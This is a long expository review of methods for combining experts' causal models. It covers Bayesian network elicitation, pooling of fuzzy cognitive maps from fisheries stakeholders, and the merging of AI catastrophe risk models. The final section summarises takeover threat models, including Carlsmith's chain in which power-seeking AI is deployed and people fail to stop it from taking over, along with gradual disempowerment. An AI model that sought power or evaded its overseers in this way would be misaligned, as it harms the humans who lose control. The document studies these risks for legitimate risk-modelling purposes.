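In *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) concentrated on the arrows and left precise probabilities for later. They began in early 2020, when large patient datasets were not public and much of the literature was unreliable. Their experts were mostly Australian clinicians. Because Australia had few cases, these clinicians had time to help, but many had little direct experience of the disease.

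Thirty-five experts contributed 126 hours, 106 of them in seven online workshops and the rest in 15 follow-up meetings, usually with one expert. Modellers opened each workshop with a draft graph and went through it one variable at a time, asking for each variable's direct causes and effects. When the group added a variable, the modellers asked whether an existing arrow had become unnecessary. If two variables affected each other, the modellers drew an arrow in only one direction and recorded the other direction in their notes.

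The team published two networks, one for infection of the respiratory system, with about 30 variables, and one for complications in other organs. They dealt with disagreement in several ways:

- **Keeping every candidate.** Experts were unsure how the virus reaches the lungs, so the graph includes three routes, although the experts thought one was less likely than the others.
- **Leaving a link out.** Some patients have dangerously low oxygen without feeling breathless. One hypothesis is that the virus affects the nervous system, but the team considered this too speculative to include.
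- **Postponing a whole model.** The immune response proved so contentious that the team deferred that network. They also judged that they could do without most of its detail.

The published graphs therefore make the discussions look more settled than they were, though the accompanying notes record many of the disputes. As with voting on arrows, leaving out the nervous system is riskier than keeping all three routes, at least for anyone who uses the graph without reading the notes.

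The modellers checked the networks by entering rough probabilities and asking whether typical cases unfolded as expected. Eleven of the follow-up meetings were reviews of a workshop's model, and ten of those included experts who had not helped to develop it. All participants could inspect the final versions. The team later built a simpler network from the complications model and fitted it to a patient database. It predicted about as well as standard statistical methods that ignore causation, which is useful for a hospital but provides little evidence about whether the arrows are right.

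### Does discussion settle disagreement or hide it?

Mascaro and colleagues report strong consensus on everything but the immune system. Some of this agreement probably reflects real knowledge of how lungs and blood vessels work. But the experts were interpreting the same literature and started from the same draft graph, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 35 independent experts would be. The outside reviewers also responded to a finished structure, and it is easier to accept an arrow that is already drawn than to think of one that is missing.

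A network for diagnosing serious causes of back pain provides better evidence, because its builders used scores as well as discussion. Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, recruited 16 experts, excluded eight who missed a deadline, and had seven left by the second workshop. The experts rated possible links from 0 to 3. A link entered the graph if its median score was high and the experts' scores were close together. The resulting network had 38 variables.

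Under this rule, the graph would omit a link that half the panel rated 3 and the other half rated 0, just as it would omit a link that nobody believed in.

Five outside specialists then reviewed the network. Hill and colleagues measured the specialists' agreement with the original panel, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and tested the network's diagnoses on patient cases. The accuracy score below is 1 for perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 for guessing.

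| Condition | Agreement with outside specialists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer or other growth | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Cauda equina syndrome (compressed nerves at the base of the spine) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 0.70 |

For infection and nerve root conditions, two groups of specialists largely agreed on a structure that did little better than guessing, though the set of cases was small. For fracture, the outside specialists exposed a problem that the first panel's consensus had hidden. Recordings of the workshops showed that the experts had distinguished fractures caused by injury from those caused by disease, but the final graph had a single fracture variable, even though nobody had argued against the distinction.

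A modeller who compresses the experts' discussion into too few variables can therefore hide dissent as effectively as social pressure can. Private first answers protect against the pressure but not against the compression. BARD's designers also accept some risk of pressure. Participants can see each other's answers as soon as they publish, and Korb and colleagues warn that this may bring back some of the biases Delphi should remove.

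Larger projects will have to rely less on discussion. Lin and colleagues point to a network of 394 variables that researchers built from the judgments of about 100 people. That network has far too many links for a group to discuss. They object that turning expert knowledge into fixed rules about arrows hides uncertainty and disagreement. They propose estimating how much each contributor knows, how accurate and confident they are, and whether they answer in good faith.

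In a smaller panel, each member could draw the graph privately before the discussion and again afterwards, which is a simpler way to find out whether they changed their minds. The IDEA protocol already collects probabilities this way. The agency can then compare the second set of graphs with the group's to see which missing arrows its experts accept and which they only stopped disputing.

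## Combining stakeholders' fuzzy cognitive maps

Fishers, farmers and local officials may know a great deal about a system, but few of them could fill in a Bayesian network's probability tables. When they help model it, they often draw fuzzy cognitive maps instead, which a modeller combines arithmetically. Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2023) report in *How to Combine Models?* that over 20,000 studies have used such maps and that a facilitator can build one with a participant within an hour.

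### How a map works

The engineer Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps in 1986 and based the first one on a newspaper editorial by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East. A map consists of concepts joined by arrows, which can form loops. Each arrow has a weight from −1, if the first concept strongly decreases the second, to +1, if it strongly increases it. The maps are called "fuzzy" because these effects are matters of degree, and so are the concepts, which can be partly active, with values between 0 and 1.

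To run a map, the modeller chooses starting values and updates them repeatedly. The new value of concept j is

Cⱼ(next) = Φ(Σ Cᵢ(now) × eᵢⱼ),

where eᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from concept i to concept j, and Φ is a function that squashes the total back into the range from 0 to 1. The simplest Φ gives 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

*Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) illustrates this with dolphins. A shark makes the dolphins cluster and flee. This tires them, so they rest, and resting dolphins attract a shark. With the simplest Φ, the map repeats these four steps forever. If the modeller keeps the shark's value at 1, to represent a shark that won't give up, the dolphins go on clustering, fleeing and tiring but never rest.

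The result is a pattern of behaviour, not a probability. Osoba and Kosko also built a map from the political scientist Graham Allison's account of how the rivalry between the United States and China could lead to war. Nearly 80% of the starting scenarios ended in war-like conflict. Because this is a share of scenarios, all counted as equally likely, it doesn't mean that war has an 80% chance.

A fuzzy cognitive map defines no joint distribution, so a missing arrow doesn't imply conditional independence as it would in a Bayesian network. It means only that one concept has no direct effect on another. The maps therefore share no conditional independences that combining them could destroy, but combining them can lose a link, the sign of a link or a feedback loop.

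### Averaging the maps

Combining maps takes three steps:

1. Merge concepts that mean the same thing, such as "fighting" and "armed conflict".
2. Write each person's weights as a matrix covering everyone's concepts, with zeros in the rows and columns for concepts that person didn't use.
3. Average the matrices, entry by entry.

*The Agentic Leash* (2026) writes the last two steps as

E = Σ vₖẼₖ,

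where Ẽₖ is person k's enlarged matrix and vₖ is that person's weight. This is linear pooling applied to causal strengths.

Suppose two experts both think conflict brings in food aid. Expert 1 thinks the aid then reduces conflict by relieving hunger, while Expert 2 thinks it increases conflict because armed groups fight over the convoys. Expert 1 also thinks conflict raises food prices, which Expert 2 never considered. Each entry below gives Expert 1's weight, then Expert 2's, then the average.

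| Cause | Effect on aid | Effect on conflict | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 0 | −0.8, +0.8 → **0** | 0 |
| Conflict | +0.6, +0.6 → **+0.6** | 0 | +0.6, 0 → **+0.3** |
| Prices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both experts think aid strongly affects conflict, but in opposite directions, so the averaged map shows no effect. Each expert's map also contains a loop between aid and conflict, which dampens conflict in Expert 1's map and feeds it in Expert 2's. The averaged map has no loop, so an agency that used it to plan food deliveries would miss the question it most needs to settle, which is whether aid reduces or increases conflict.

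Unequal weights don't solve this. If Expert 1 gets a weight of 0.7 and Expert 2 gets 0.3, the link becomes −0.32, a mild effect that neither expert believes in.

Osoba and Kosko describe how giving every concept an opposite keeps such disputes visible. Expert 1's link then runs from aid to peace with a weight of +0.8. After averaging, aid increases both peace and conflict, each with a weight of +0.4. However, this doubles the number of concepts and quadruples the size of the matrix, and the agency still has to decide what it means for aid to promote both.

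### What a zero means

The link from conflict to prices has a different problem. Its weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because averaging counts Expert 2's omission of the link as a judgment that conflict has no effect on prices.

According to Schuerkamp and colleagues, the standard method avoids this by averaging each link only over the people who drew it, which restores the weight of 0.6. But it can also preserve one person's mistake. In their example, one participant thinks exercise makes people eat so much more that they lose the benefits. Even if 99 other people had considered and rejected that link, the standard method would still include it with its original weight.

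Neither method distinguishes a link that an expert rejected from one the expert never considered. Asking experts which causes they considered, as Friedenberg and Halpern do for structural equations, would solve this. *Phantom Node Estimation in FCM Mixtures*, a paper from December 2024, instead adds "phantom" concepts to the experts' maps before mixing them, to allow for causes the experts may have left out. It warns that too many of these additions obscure the real system.

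Averaging signs can also blur the difference between strength and agreement. Osoba and Kosko suggest asking experts only whether each effect is positive, negative or absent, because people agree more readily on signs than on exact weights. The average of many experts' answers is then used as the strength of the effect. But an average of +0.5 could mean that half the experts drew a positive link and the rest drew none, or that three-quarters drew a positive link and a quarter drew a negative one.

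### Loops that nobody drew

Averaging fuzzy cognitive maps always produces another fuzzy cognitive map, even if the links form a loop. Osoba and Kosko consider this a major advantage over DAGs. The famine experts whose majority votes formed a loop could combine their models this way, but averaging wouldn't make the loop any more believable.

Suppose we replace "yield" with "poor harvest" and each of those experts gives every arrow in their map a weight of +1. Two of the three experts include each arrow in the loop, so its average weight is about 0.67. With the simplest Φ, a poor harvest in the averaged map leads to famine, then conflict, then another poor harvest, and so on forever. No expert's own map produces this cycle, because in each one the effects of a poor harvest die out within three steps.

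As with DAGs, keeping only unanimous links would prevent new loops. But Schuerkamp and colleagues point out that unanimity and majority rules can break loops that people drew, whereas keeping every link preserves them. Modellers often choose fuzzy cognitive maps because they can represent feedback, so they should check each loop in the combined map against the originals.

### Anglers, managers and pike

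Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, tested whether combined maps could match scientists' understanding of a fishery. In workshops for members of angling clubs in north-western Germany, 135 anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers each drew a map of what affects the pike population. Everyone started from the same set of concepts but could add others, and the final list had 19. The researchers also averaged the maps of 17 fisheries scientists as a reference.

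The first author's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), reprints the study with its supplementary results. Of the links that were strong in either the scientists' map or the map combining all three groups, about 70% were strong in both. This overlap with the scientists' map was 53% to 63% for the separate groups' maps and about 30% for a map averaged from random ones.

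The researchers made that combined map by averaging within each group and then taking the median of the three groups' weights for each link. They also tried other methods and compared the maps' structure and their behaviour in 10,000 random scenarios. The errors below are relative to the worst map in the comparison, which has an error of 1, and the overall score is one minus the average of the two errors.

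| Method | Error in structure | Error in behaviour | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average everyone at once | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Average within groups, then average the groups | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Average within groups, then weight the groups | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Average within groups, then take the median | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The median removed three-quarters of the error in structure but only a third of the error in behaviour, compared with averaging everyone at once. A map can therefore have much the same structure as the scientists' map and still respond quite differently to a policy change.

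Crowd size also affected the methods differently. When the researchers averaged everyone at once, adding people improved the map at first and then made it worse, but the map kept improving with more people if they pooled within groups first.

Aminpour and colleagues attribute this to social influence. Anglers talk to other anglers and read the same magazines, so a larger sample of them reinforces their shared biases, whereas pooling across groups lets different biases cancel. But they assumed this influence without measuring it, and the arithmetic suggests two other explanations.

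Pooling by group changes each person's weight. On a link that everyone drew, averaging the three groups gives each fisheries manager more than four times the weight of each angler. Of the fisheries managers, 85% had taken a fisheries management course, compared with 7% of the anglers. Some of the improvement may come from giving more weight to people who had studied the subject.

Pooling by group also weakens or removes eccentric links. Suppose one angler draws a link with a weight of 0.9 and nobody else draws it. Averaging everyone at once keeps the weight at 0.9, because the study averaged only over people who drew the link. If the other two groups count as zero, averaging the groups reduces the weight to 0.3, and taking the median removes the link. A larger crowd will contain more of these links, which could explain why adding people eventually made the simple average worse. Repeating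 the analysis with people assigned to groups at random would show how much of the benefit comes from weakening or removing these links.

The researchers acknowledge that the scientists' map isn't necessarily correct either. German anglers have to take a 30-hour course that covers aquatic ecology, so they may agree with the scientists partly because they were taught the same things.

### Does diversity help?

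*The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method for striped bass in Massachusetts. In an earlier version of the study, in Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers drew maps online. Eight fisheries experts then rated the combined maps without knowing which group each came from. The table shows their average ratings, converted from a seven-point scale.

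| Map | Accuracy of structure | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 65% | 75% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

The experts also judged about 20% of the diverse map to be wrong, counting both unnecessary and missing concepts, compared with 32% to 55% for the other maps.

These ratings don't isolate the effect of diversity. The researchers made each group's map by averaging, but to make the diverse map they also took the median of the group maps, which removes links found in only one group. A fairer test would be to split the fisheries managers into three subgroups and take the median of their maps too. In the pike study, the full crowd was as diverse when the researchers averaged everyone at once, yet that method scored only 0.36.

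The published striped bass study also simulated groups based on patterns in people's maps and compared their combined maps with an established model for managing the fishery. More diverse groups did better. *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* (Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray, 2021) explains how to create such virtual participants. The probability that a participant's map includes a link equals the share of real group members who drew it, and the link's weight is drawn from a bell curve fitted to the weights those members gave it. Because the method draws each link separately, a virtual fisher's map can mix parts of different people's causal stories. *Stakeholder diversity matters*, a later study of a bonefish fishery, also found an advantage for diverse groups, but it pooled estimates of the fishery's condition and trends instead of maps.

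A combined map can match a scientific model and still fail to represent some of the participants. If the three groups give a link average weights of −0.6, +0.5 and +0.6, the median is +0.5, and the combined map doesn't show that the first group thought the effect was negative. A fisheries agency that needs the anglers' cooperation should keep their map as well as the combined one.

### Choosing weights and merging concepts

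Osoba and Kosko note that if the experts resemble a random sample of some population, the average of their maps approaches that population's average map as the number of experts grows. This is a reason to weight the experts equally if the modeller wants the population's view. Averaging doesn't protect against errors that most of the population shares.

Modellers can also weight people by experience, or ask participants to rate one another's credibility. Schuerkamp and colleagues reviewed eight alternatives to the standard method and found that only two of the papers proposing them had compared their results with those of the standard method. Only two of the alternatives changed which concepts or links enter the map. The other six concentrated on the weights, so they couldn't remove a link that one participant had drawn by mistake.

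The facilitator's decisions about which concepts to merge can matter as much as the weights. In the striped bass study, everyone had to include five concepts, such as water temperature, and could add any others. The researchers then gave similar concepts a common name. Suppose one of two fishers writes "poaching" and the other writes "illegal fishing", and each gives the link to the fish stock a weight of −0.9. If the modeller averages the maps and counts a missing link as zero, the combined map has two links of −0.45 when the concepts are kept separate, but one link of −0.9 when they are merged first.

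Merging concepts can also create feedback. If one person thinks hunger leads to conflict and another thinks conflict leads to crop losses, merging hunger and crop losses into "food shortage" produces a loop. The loop may be real, but the facilitator has added the step from crop losses to hunger, which neither person drew. Participants should therefore see the list of merged concepts before anyone runs the map. The pike study largely avoided the problem by supplying a standard list of concepts, and it says it is unclear whether its results would hold where people seriously disagree about what belongs in the system.

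### Maps from language models

Researchers have begun to use language models to build maps from documents. *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) describes a system that turns a map into a written summary and then reconstructs the map from the text. To reconstruct it, the language model lists the nouns, narrows them to a set of concepts, looks for causal claims that connect them, and sets each link's weight according to the wording. It can also quote the passage behind each link. *The Agentic Leash* applies this kind of extraction to articles and combines the resulting maps with the averaging formula.

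Narrowing nouns down to concepts involves the same choices a facilitator makes when merging concepts. If one language model reads every document, it may name concepts more consistently than several facilitators would, but it may also repeat the same mistake in every map. Setting weights from wording is also difficult, because a cautious writer and a confident one can describe the same effect very differently. A link's absence from an article is weak evidence that its author rejects the link, since authors leave out much of what they believe. Authors can at least use the quotations to check the links the model did find.

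*LLM for the development of FCM* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The user names the concepts, the language model extracts data about them, and a separate learning procedure fits the weights to the data. This avoids relying on the language model's causal judgments, but the weights don't record anyone else's either, so a modeller shouldn't average such a map with the stakeholders' maps as if it came from another participant.

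## Combining models of AI catastrophe

Deciding which concepts mean the same thing is even harder when models describe events that have never happened. People who study catastrophic risks from AI disagree about what a catastrophe would be, what would lead to it, and how likely it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two linked tasks: tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. It finds that most existing work does the two tasks separately and that published attempts at quantification tend to overlook how events depend on one another.

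### Three accounts of what could go wrong

In a 2022 paper, Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely it is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the argument into an interactive model, explains that Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation.
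2. There are strong incentives to build it.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do.
4. Some of the power-seeking systems are deployed anyway and do enormous damage.
5. People fail to stop them from taking over.
6. The takeover destroys humanity's potential or severely curtails it.

Carlsmith's original figures gave a risk of about 5%.

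In the gradual disempowerment account, set out in 2025, AI systems replace people in the economy, in government and in producing culture, and each loss of human influence makes the others more likely. People could end up with no say over their future even if no AI system tried to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks.

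*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack by people who use AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. To succeed, an attacker has to complete every step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

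The three accounts use several of the same words for different things:

| | Carlsmith's chain | Gradual disempowerment | Cyberattack models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main variables | Feasibility, incentives, alignment difficulty, deployment, takeover | Human influence over the economy, the state and culture | Attackers, attempts, success at each step, damage per attack |
| AI capability | Planning, strategic awareness and advanced skills | Ability to replace people | Hardest task solved on a security benchmark |
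| Deployment | Someone puts a power-seeking system to use | Society comes to rely on AI | Attackers have unrestricted access to AI |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Lasting loss of human influence | Expected damage in dollars per year |

"Damage" is particularly easy to misread because its meaning differs between models. Participants in a workshop on Carlsmith's chain discussed a trillion dollars of damage as a step towards takeover, and weren't sure whether to include spending on defence. In the cyberattack models, damage is the final result, and human criminals cause it.

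Even forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive aren't interchangeable. The same workshop distinguished transformative AI, defined by its effect on the world, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined by performance on tests, and from the planning systems in Carlsmith's first premise. Using a forecast of transformative AI for that premise would bring in assumptions about AI's impact that later premises are supposed to cover.

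### Four ways to pool the same two opinions

Even if experts agree on every definition and every arrow, the order of pooling can decide the answer. Suppose a catastrophe requires three successive steps, each possible only if the one before it has happened. Expert 1 gives each step a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.9³, or 72.9%. Expert 2 gives each step 10%, for a risk of 0.1%. With equal weights, four reasonable methods give four different results:

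| Method | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average the final risks | (0.729 + 0.001) ÷ 2 | 36.5% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Pool all the paths geometrically | 0.027 ÷ 0.444 | 6.1% |
| Pool the final yes or no geometrically | 0.027 ÷ 0.547 | 4.9% |

Averaging the experts' final risks makes sense when they differ at every step because of one underlying question, such as whether capable AI could outwit the people overseeing it. Averaging each step makes sense when they differ over separate questions, as with drought and instability. If one of the experts is right about everything with probability q, and otherwise each step is a separate toss-up between them, the risk is 12.5% plus 24q percentage points, or 24.5% when q is one half.

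The chain can stop at the first, second or third step, or continue to catastrophe. Expert 1 gives these four endings probabilities of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729, and Expert 2 gives them 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Geometric pooling over paths takes the geometric mean for each ending, which gives 0.3, 0.09, 0.027 and 0.027. These add up to 0.444.

The pooled chance of the first step is only 32%, even though the experts' estimates of 90% and 10% are symmetrical around 50%. As in the famine example, geometric pooling lowers the probability of situations whose consequences the experts dispute. The first step is such a situation, because the experts also disagree about the two steps that would follow it.

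Pooling only the final yes-or-no answer means adding up each expert's probabilities for the three harmless endings before averaging across experts. The experts give "no catastrophe" 27.1% and 99.9%, which have a geometric mean of 0.520, whereas the harmless paths total 0.417 when pooled separately. The score for catastrophe is 0.027 either way, so its share of the total falls. A government that acts on any risk above 10% would act under the first two methods but not under the last two.

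### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

The essay "'Dissolving' AI Risk", by the pseudonymous Froolow, argued that analysts overestimate the danger because they use a single number for each of Carlsmith's premises. Replacing each number with a range of possible values lowered the estimated risk. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces the effect. As the uncertainty about each premise grows, the median risk falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%.

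The three-step chain shows why. Suppose one analyst thinks each step's probability is either 90% or 10%, with equal chances and no connection between the steps. The risk of catastrophe then has four possible values:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half the cases and below 10% in seven cases out of eight. But its mean is still 12.5%, the same as if the analyst had given each step 50%. Someone deciding whether to pay for protection should use the mean, because it includes the one case in eight where the danger is very high. The article therefore calls the apparent reduction in risk an illusion. It adds that if survival, rather than catastrophe, required several things to happen, the same method would make catastrophe look more likely.

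The article contrasts this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found that allowing for uncertainty made an empty galaxy much less surprising. That effect is real because they asked for the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one, which depends on the lower end of the distribution. The question about AI concerns the probability of a single event, which depends on the mean.

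This reply to Froolow is right if the premises are independent, as both it and the interactive model assume. The article concedes that they probably aren't. If the analyst thinks all three premises have the same unknown probability, equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the mean risk is 36.5%, compared with 12.5% if the probabilities were independent. Uncertainty about something that affects every premise can therefore raise the mean risk.

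The reviews of Carlsmith's paper suggest that the method of combining estimates matters in practice. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked several researchers for their own probabilities, and their median risk estimate was 9.15%. When the interactive model fits a separate distribution to each premise and samples from each independently, half the results fall below 1%. A reviewer who gives middling probabilities for every premise gets a middling product, but a set of independent draws often includes a very low probability, which pulls the product down.

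The spread still matters for deciding what to study. Suppose a government programme costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. With the independent steps in the table, it is worth 12.5 − 10 = 2.5 on average. If research could first reveal the true probability of each step, the government would pay for the programme only when the risk was 72.9%, for an average gain of about 7.9. The research would be worth up to the difference, about 7.9 − 2.5 = 5.4.

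### Early attempts to combine the arguments

The interactive model came out of Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project that aimed to treat conflicting models of AI risk as competing experts and weigh them against one another. Its published model has only one detailed causal account, Carlsmith's. It also includes several "outside view" arguments, which compare AI with earlier cases, such as failed predictions of extinction or past forecasts about technology. Users choose how much weight to give each reviewer and argument. Participants in the later workshop thought the outside view deserved as much weight as the detailed model, which was more than the default setting gave it.

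Some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, and the model shows no result for a few of them. Its summary of expert opinion therefore leaves out some of the people who disagreed most with its structure.

Another early model, an entry in an essay competition, replaced the chain with a Bayesian network of eleven propositions. Some shared a common cause, such as whether a workable design for AGI existed, and the network could represent this dependence, which multiplying separate probabilities would leave out. It gave a risk of about 1.7% by 2070, or 5.3% if AGI had been built by then. But one person chose all the arrows and took many of the inputs from other people's work, so the result combined numbers from several sources but not their causal models.

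### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray and colleagues asked human experts about only one of their nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert followed the same IDEA protocol as in the pollinator study and gave 50 estimates, with ranges, of how AI at different levels of ability would change the parts of the model.

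For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five imaginary experts. On ransomware, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its parts. The increase in total risk implied by the human answers could be more than ten times the increase implied by Claude's.

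To combine the answers, the researchers repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew every part of the model from that expert's estimates. This method gives 36.5% in the three-step example. It keeps together the views of an expert who thinks AI helps attackers at every stage.

Within one expert's answers, however, the parts are independent once the AI's benchmark score is fixed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at SaferAI, write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Fixing the benchmark score accounts for part of this connection, but only as far as the benchmark measures the relevant abilities.

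Assuming independence can change the expected damage considerably. Suppose an expert thinks there will be either 100 or 1,000 successful attacks a year, costing either $10,000 or $100,000 each, and considers both values of each quantity equally likely. If the number of attacks and the cost per attack are independent, the expected annual damage is $30.25 million. If costly attacks attract more criminals, so that the high values occur together, it is $50.5 million. If costly attacks lead businesses to improve their defences, so that a high cost per attack occurs with few attacks, it is $10 million.

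Modelling such links requires more judgments from the experts, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the extra numbers could cancel out the benefit of including them.

In an online discussion of the models, a critic made a broader objection. Experts may agree on narrow questions and still disagree about the total damage. If so, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and a model won't show that disagreement if the organisers choose its structure and ask experts only the narrow questions. The critic would ask experts directly how much damage they expect and use the detailed answers as background.

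The modellers replied that if experts are asked such a broad question, each may imagine a different scenario, so their answers would differ even if they agreed about the facts. Narrow questions get everyone to consider the same scenario and show which step contributes most to the risk. But the modellers accepted that the experts' different interpretations might contain useful information, and they hoped to use both approaches.

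Asking experts for both narrow answers and direct estimates of the damage would also help to settle the argument. The modellers could calculate the damage that each expert's narrow answers imply and compare it with that expert's direct estimate. If the two differed widely for most of the panel, the experts probably wouldn't accept the model's structure, even if they agreed closely on its inputs.

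### Testing two models for compatibility

Carlsmith's chain and the ransomware model fail Alrajeh and colleagues' test for merging models, which requires one model to give a more detailed account of each shared variable. Suppose we treat AI capability and damage as shared. In the ransomware model, capability affects damage through the number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the cost of each attack. In Carlsmith's chain, it does so through the deployment of power-seeking systems. Each model lacks the other's direct causes of damage, so neither is a more detailed version of the other.

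Renaming the variables so that the models share none would let them pass the test, but the merged model would then be two unconnected graphs. It couldn't be used to answer questions that involve both, such as what would happen if criminals stole a power-seeking system. Under the looser form of the test, damage would have the causes from both models, but its value would be undefined when both sets of causes were active, as they would be after such a theft.

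A more useful merger would add variables. Damage by criminals and damage by AI acting on its own could be separate variables with a common cause, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks. The experts would have to supply the new probabilities, but news of such a break-in could then raise the estimates of both risks. Adding gradual disempowerment would also require separate variables for different times, because in that account economic and political influence affect each other over time.

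The nine cyberattack models are easier to combine because they all estimate damage in dollars per year. Their expected damages can be added whether or not the attacks are related, provided that no attack or attacker is counted twice. Three of the scenarios involve attackers of the same skill level, so they need to be checked for double counting. The chance of a very bad year, however, depends on how the attacks are related. If each of the nine has a 10% chance of going badly in a given year and they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 61%. If a single advance in AI drives them all, that chance is only 10%, but all nine go badly together.

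### Merging causal chains with language models

Building such models by hand takes a long time, so some researchers are trying to extract them from documents. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, describes AMTAIR, a successor to MTAIR designed to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. Carlsmith's paper suits this approach because it states its premises and probabilities explicitly. Most writing about AI risk doesn't, so a language model would have to supply much of the structure.

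Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, goes further and merges the extracted chains. Marx built the system for a hackathon in April 2026 and demonstrated it on a US report about biological threats. It works in four stages:

1. A language model reads the report and writes out causal chains, each running from a source of risk to a harm.
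2. The system finds the two most similar descriptions and asks a language model to suggest a common name.
3. A second call to a language model scores the merger from 0 to 10. The system accepts scores of at least 8, unless the merger would create a loop, and then looks for the next pair.
4. A language model estimates the probabilities and the size of each harm.

Similar wording doesn't reliably indicate the same meaning. Before merging, one of Marx's chains included the selection of resistant bacteria in livestock, and another included the emergence of resistant strains from overprescribing in clinics. After merging, the graph had only a single node for resistant strains emerging in place of these two descriptions. If both were merged into that node, the graph now connects antibiotics on farms to infections in hospitals, which neither chain did. That connection may be real, but it came from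 the merger, not the report. In a model of AI risk, merging "loss of control" over one escaped system with "loss of control" over society could create a false path just as easily.

As with voting on arrows one at a time, the check for loops can make the final graph depend on the order in which the system processes pairs. The system also never rechecks a pair it has rejected.

The probabilities lose information too. For each event, the language model gives one probability that applies if any of the event's causes has happened. If an attack requires both a pathogen and a way to spread it, the system would still give the attack the same probability whether one or both were present.

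Marx presents the work as a proof of concept, advises against basing decisions on its estimates, and says that judging the extracted chains would require expertise in biological risk. A panel of experts could still use the output as a draft to correct, if each merged node kept a link to the passages it came from.

### Keeping several models

At the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper, 22 experts largely agreed that the field should expect to use several models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs a model that is accurate near the limit of acceptable danger, while someone choosing between safety measures needs one that represents their effects correctly. Two models can also give different estimates of the total damage but rank the safety measures in the same order, which may be enough for the decision.

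Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging models, as weather forecasters do when they weight each model by its past accuracy. Forecasters can check their models every day, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened. The weights would therefore have to come mostly from judgment.

Agreement among SaferAI's nine models would be weak evidence, because they all rely on the same two benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues write that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover just some of the ways things could go wrong. Averaging several such models wouldn't correct for this omission.

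### Separating doubt from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability conceals too much. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Three numbers describe their situation:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star, or 1/6, because only one side definitely has one.
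- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against a star, or 4/6, because only two sides definitely have none.
- **Probability** is 1/3, if the unseen sides resemble the ones already seen.

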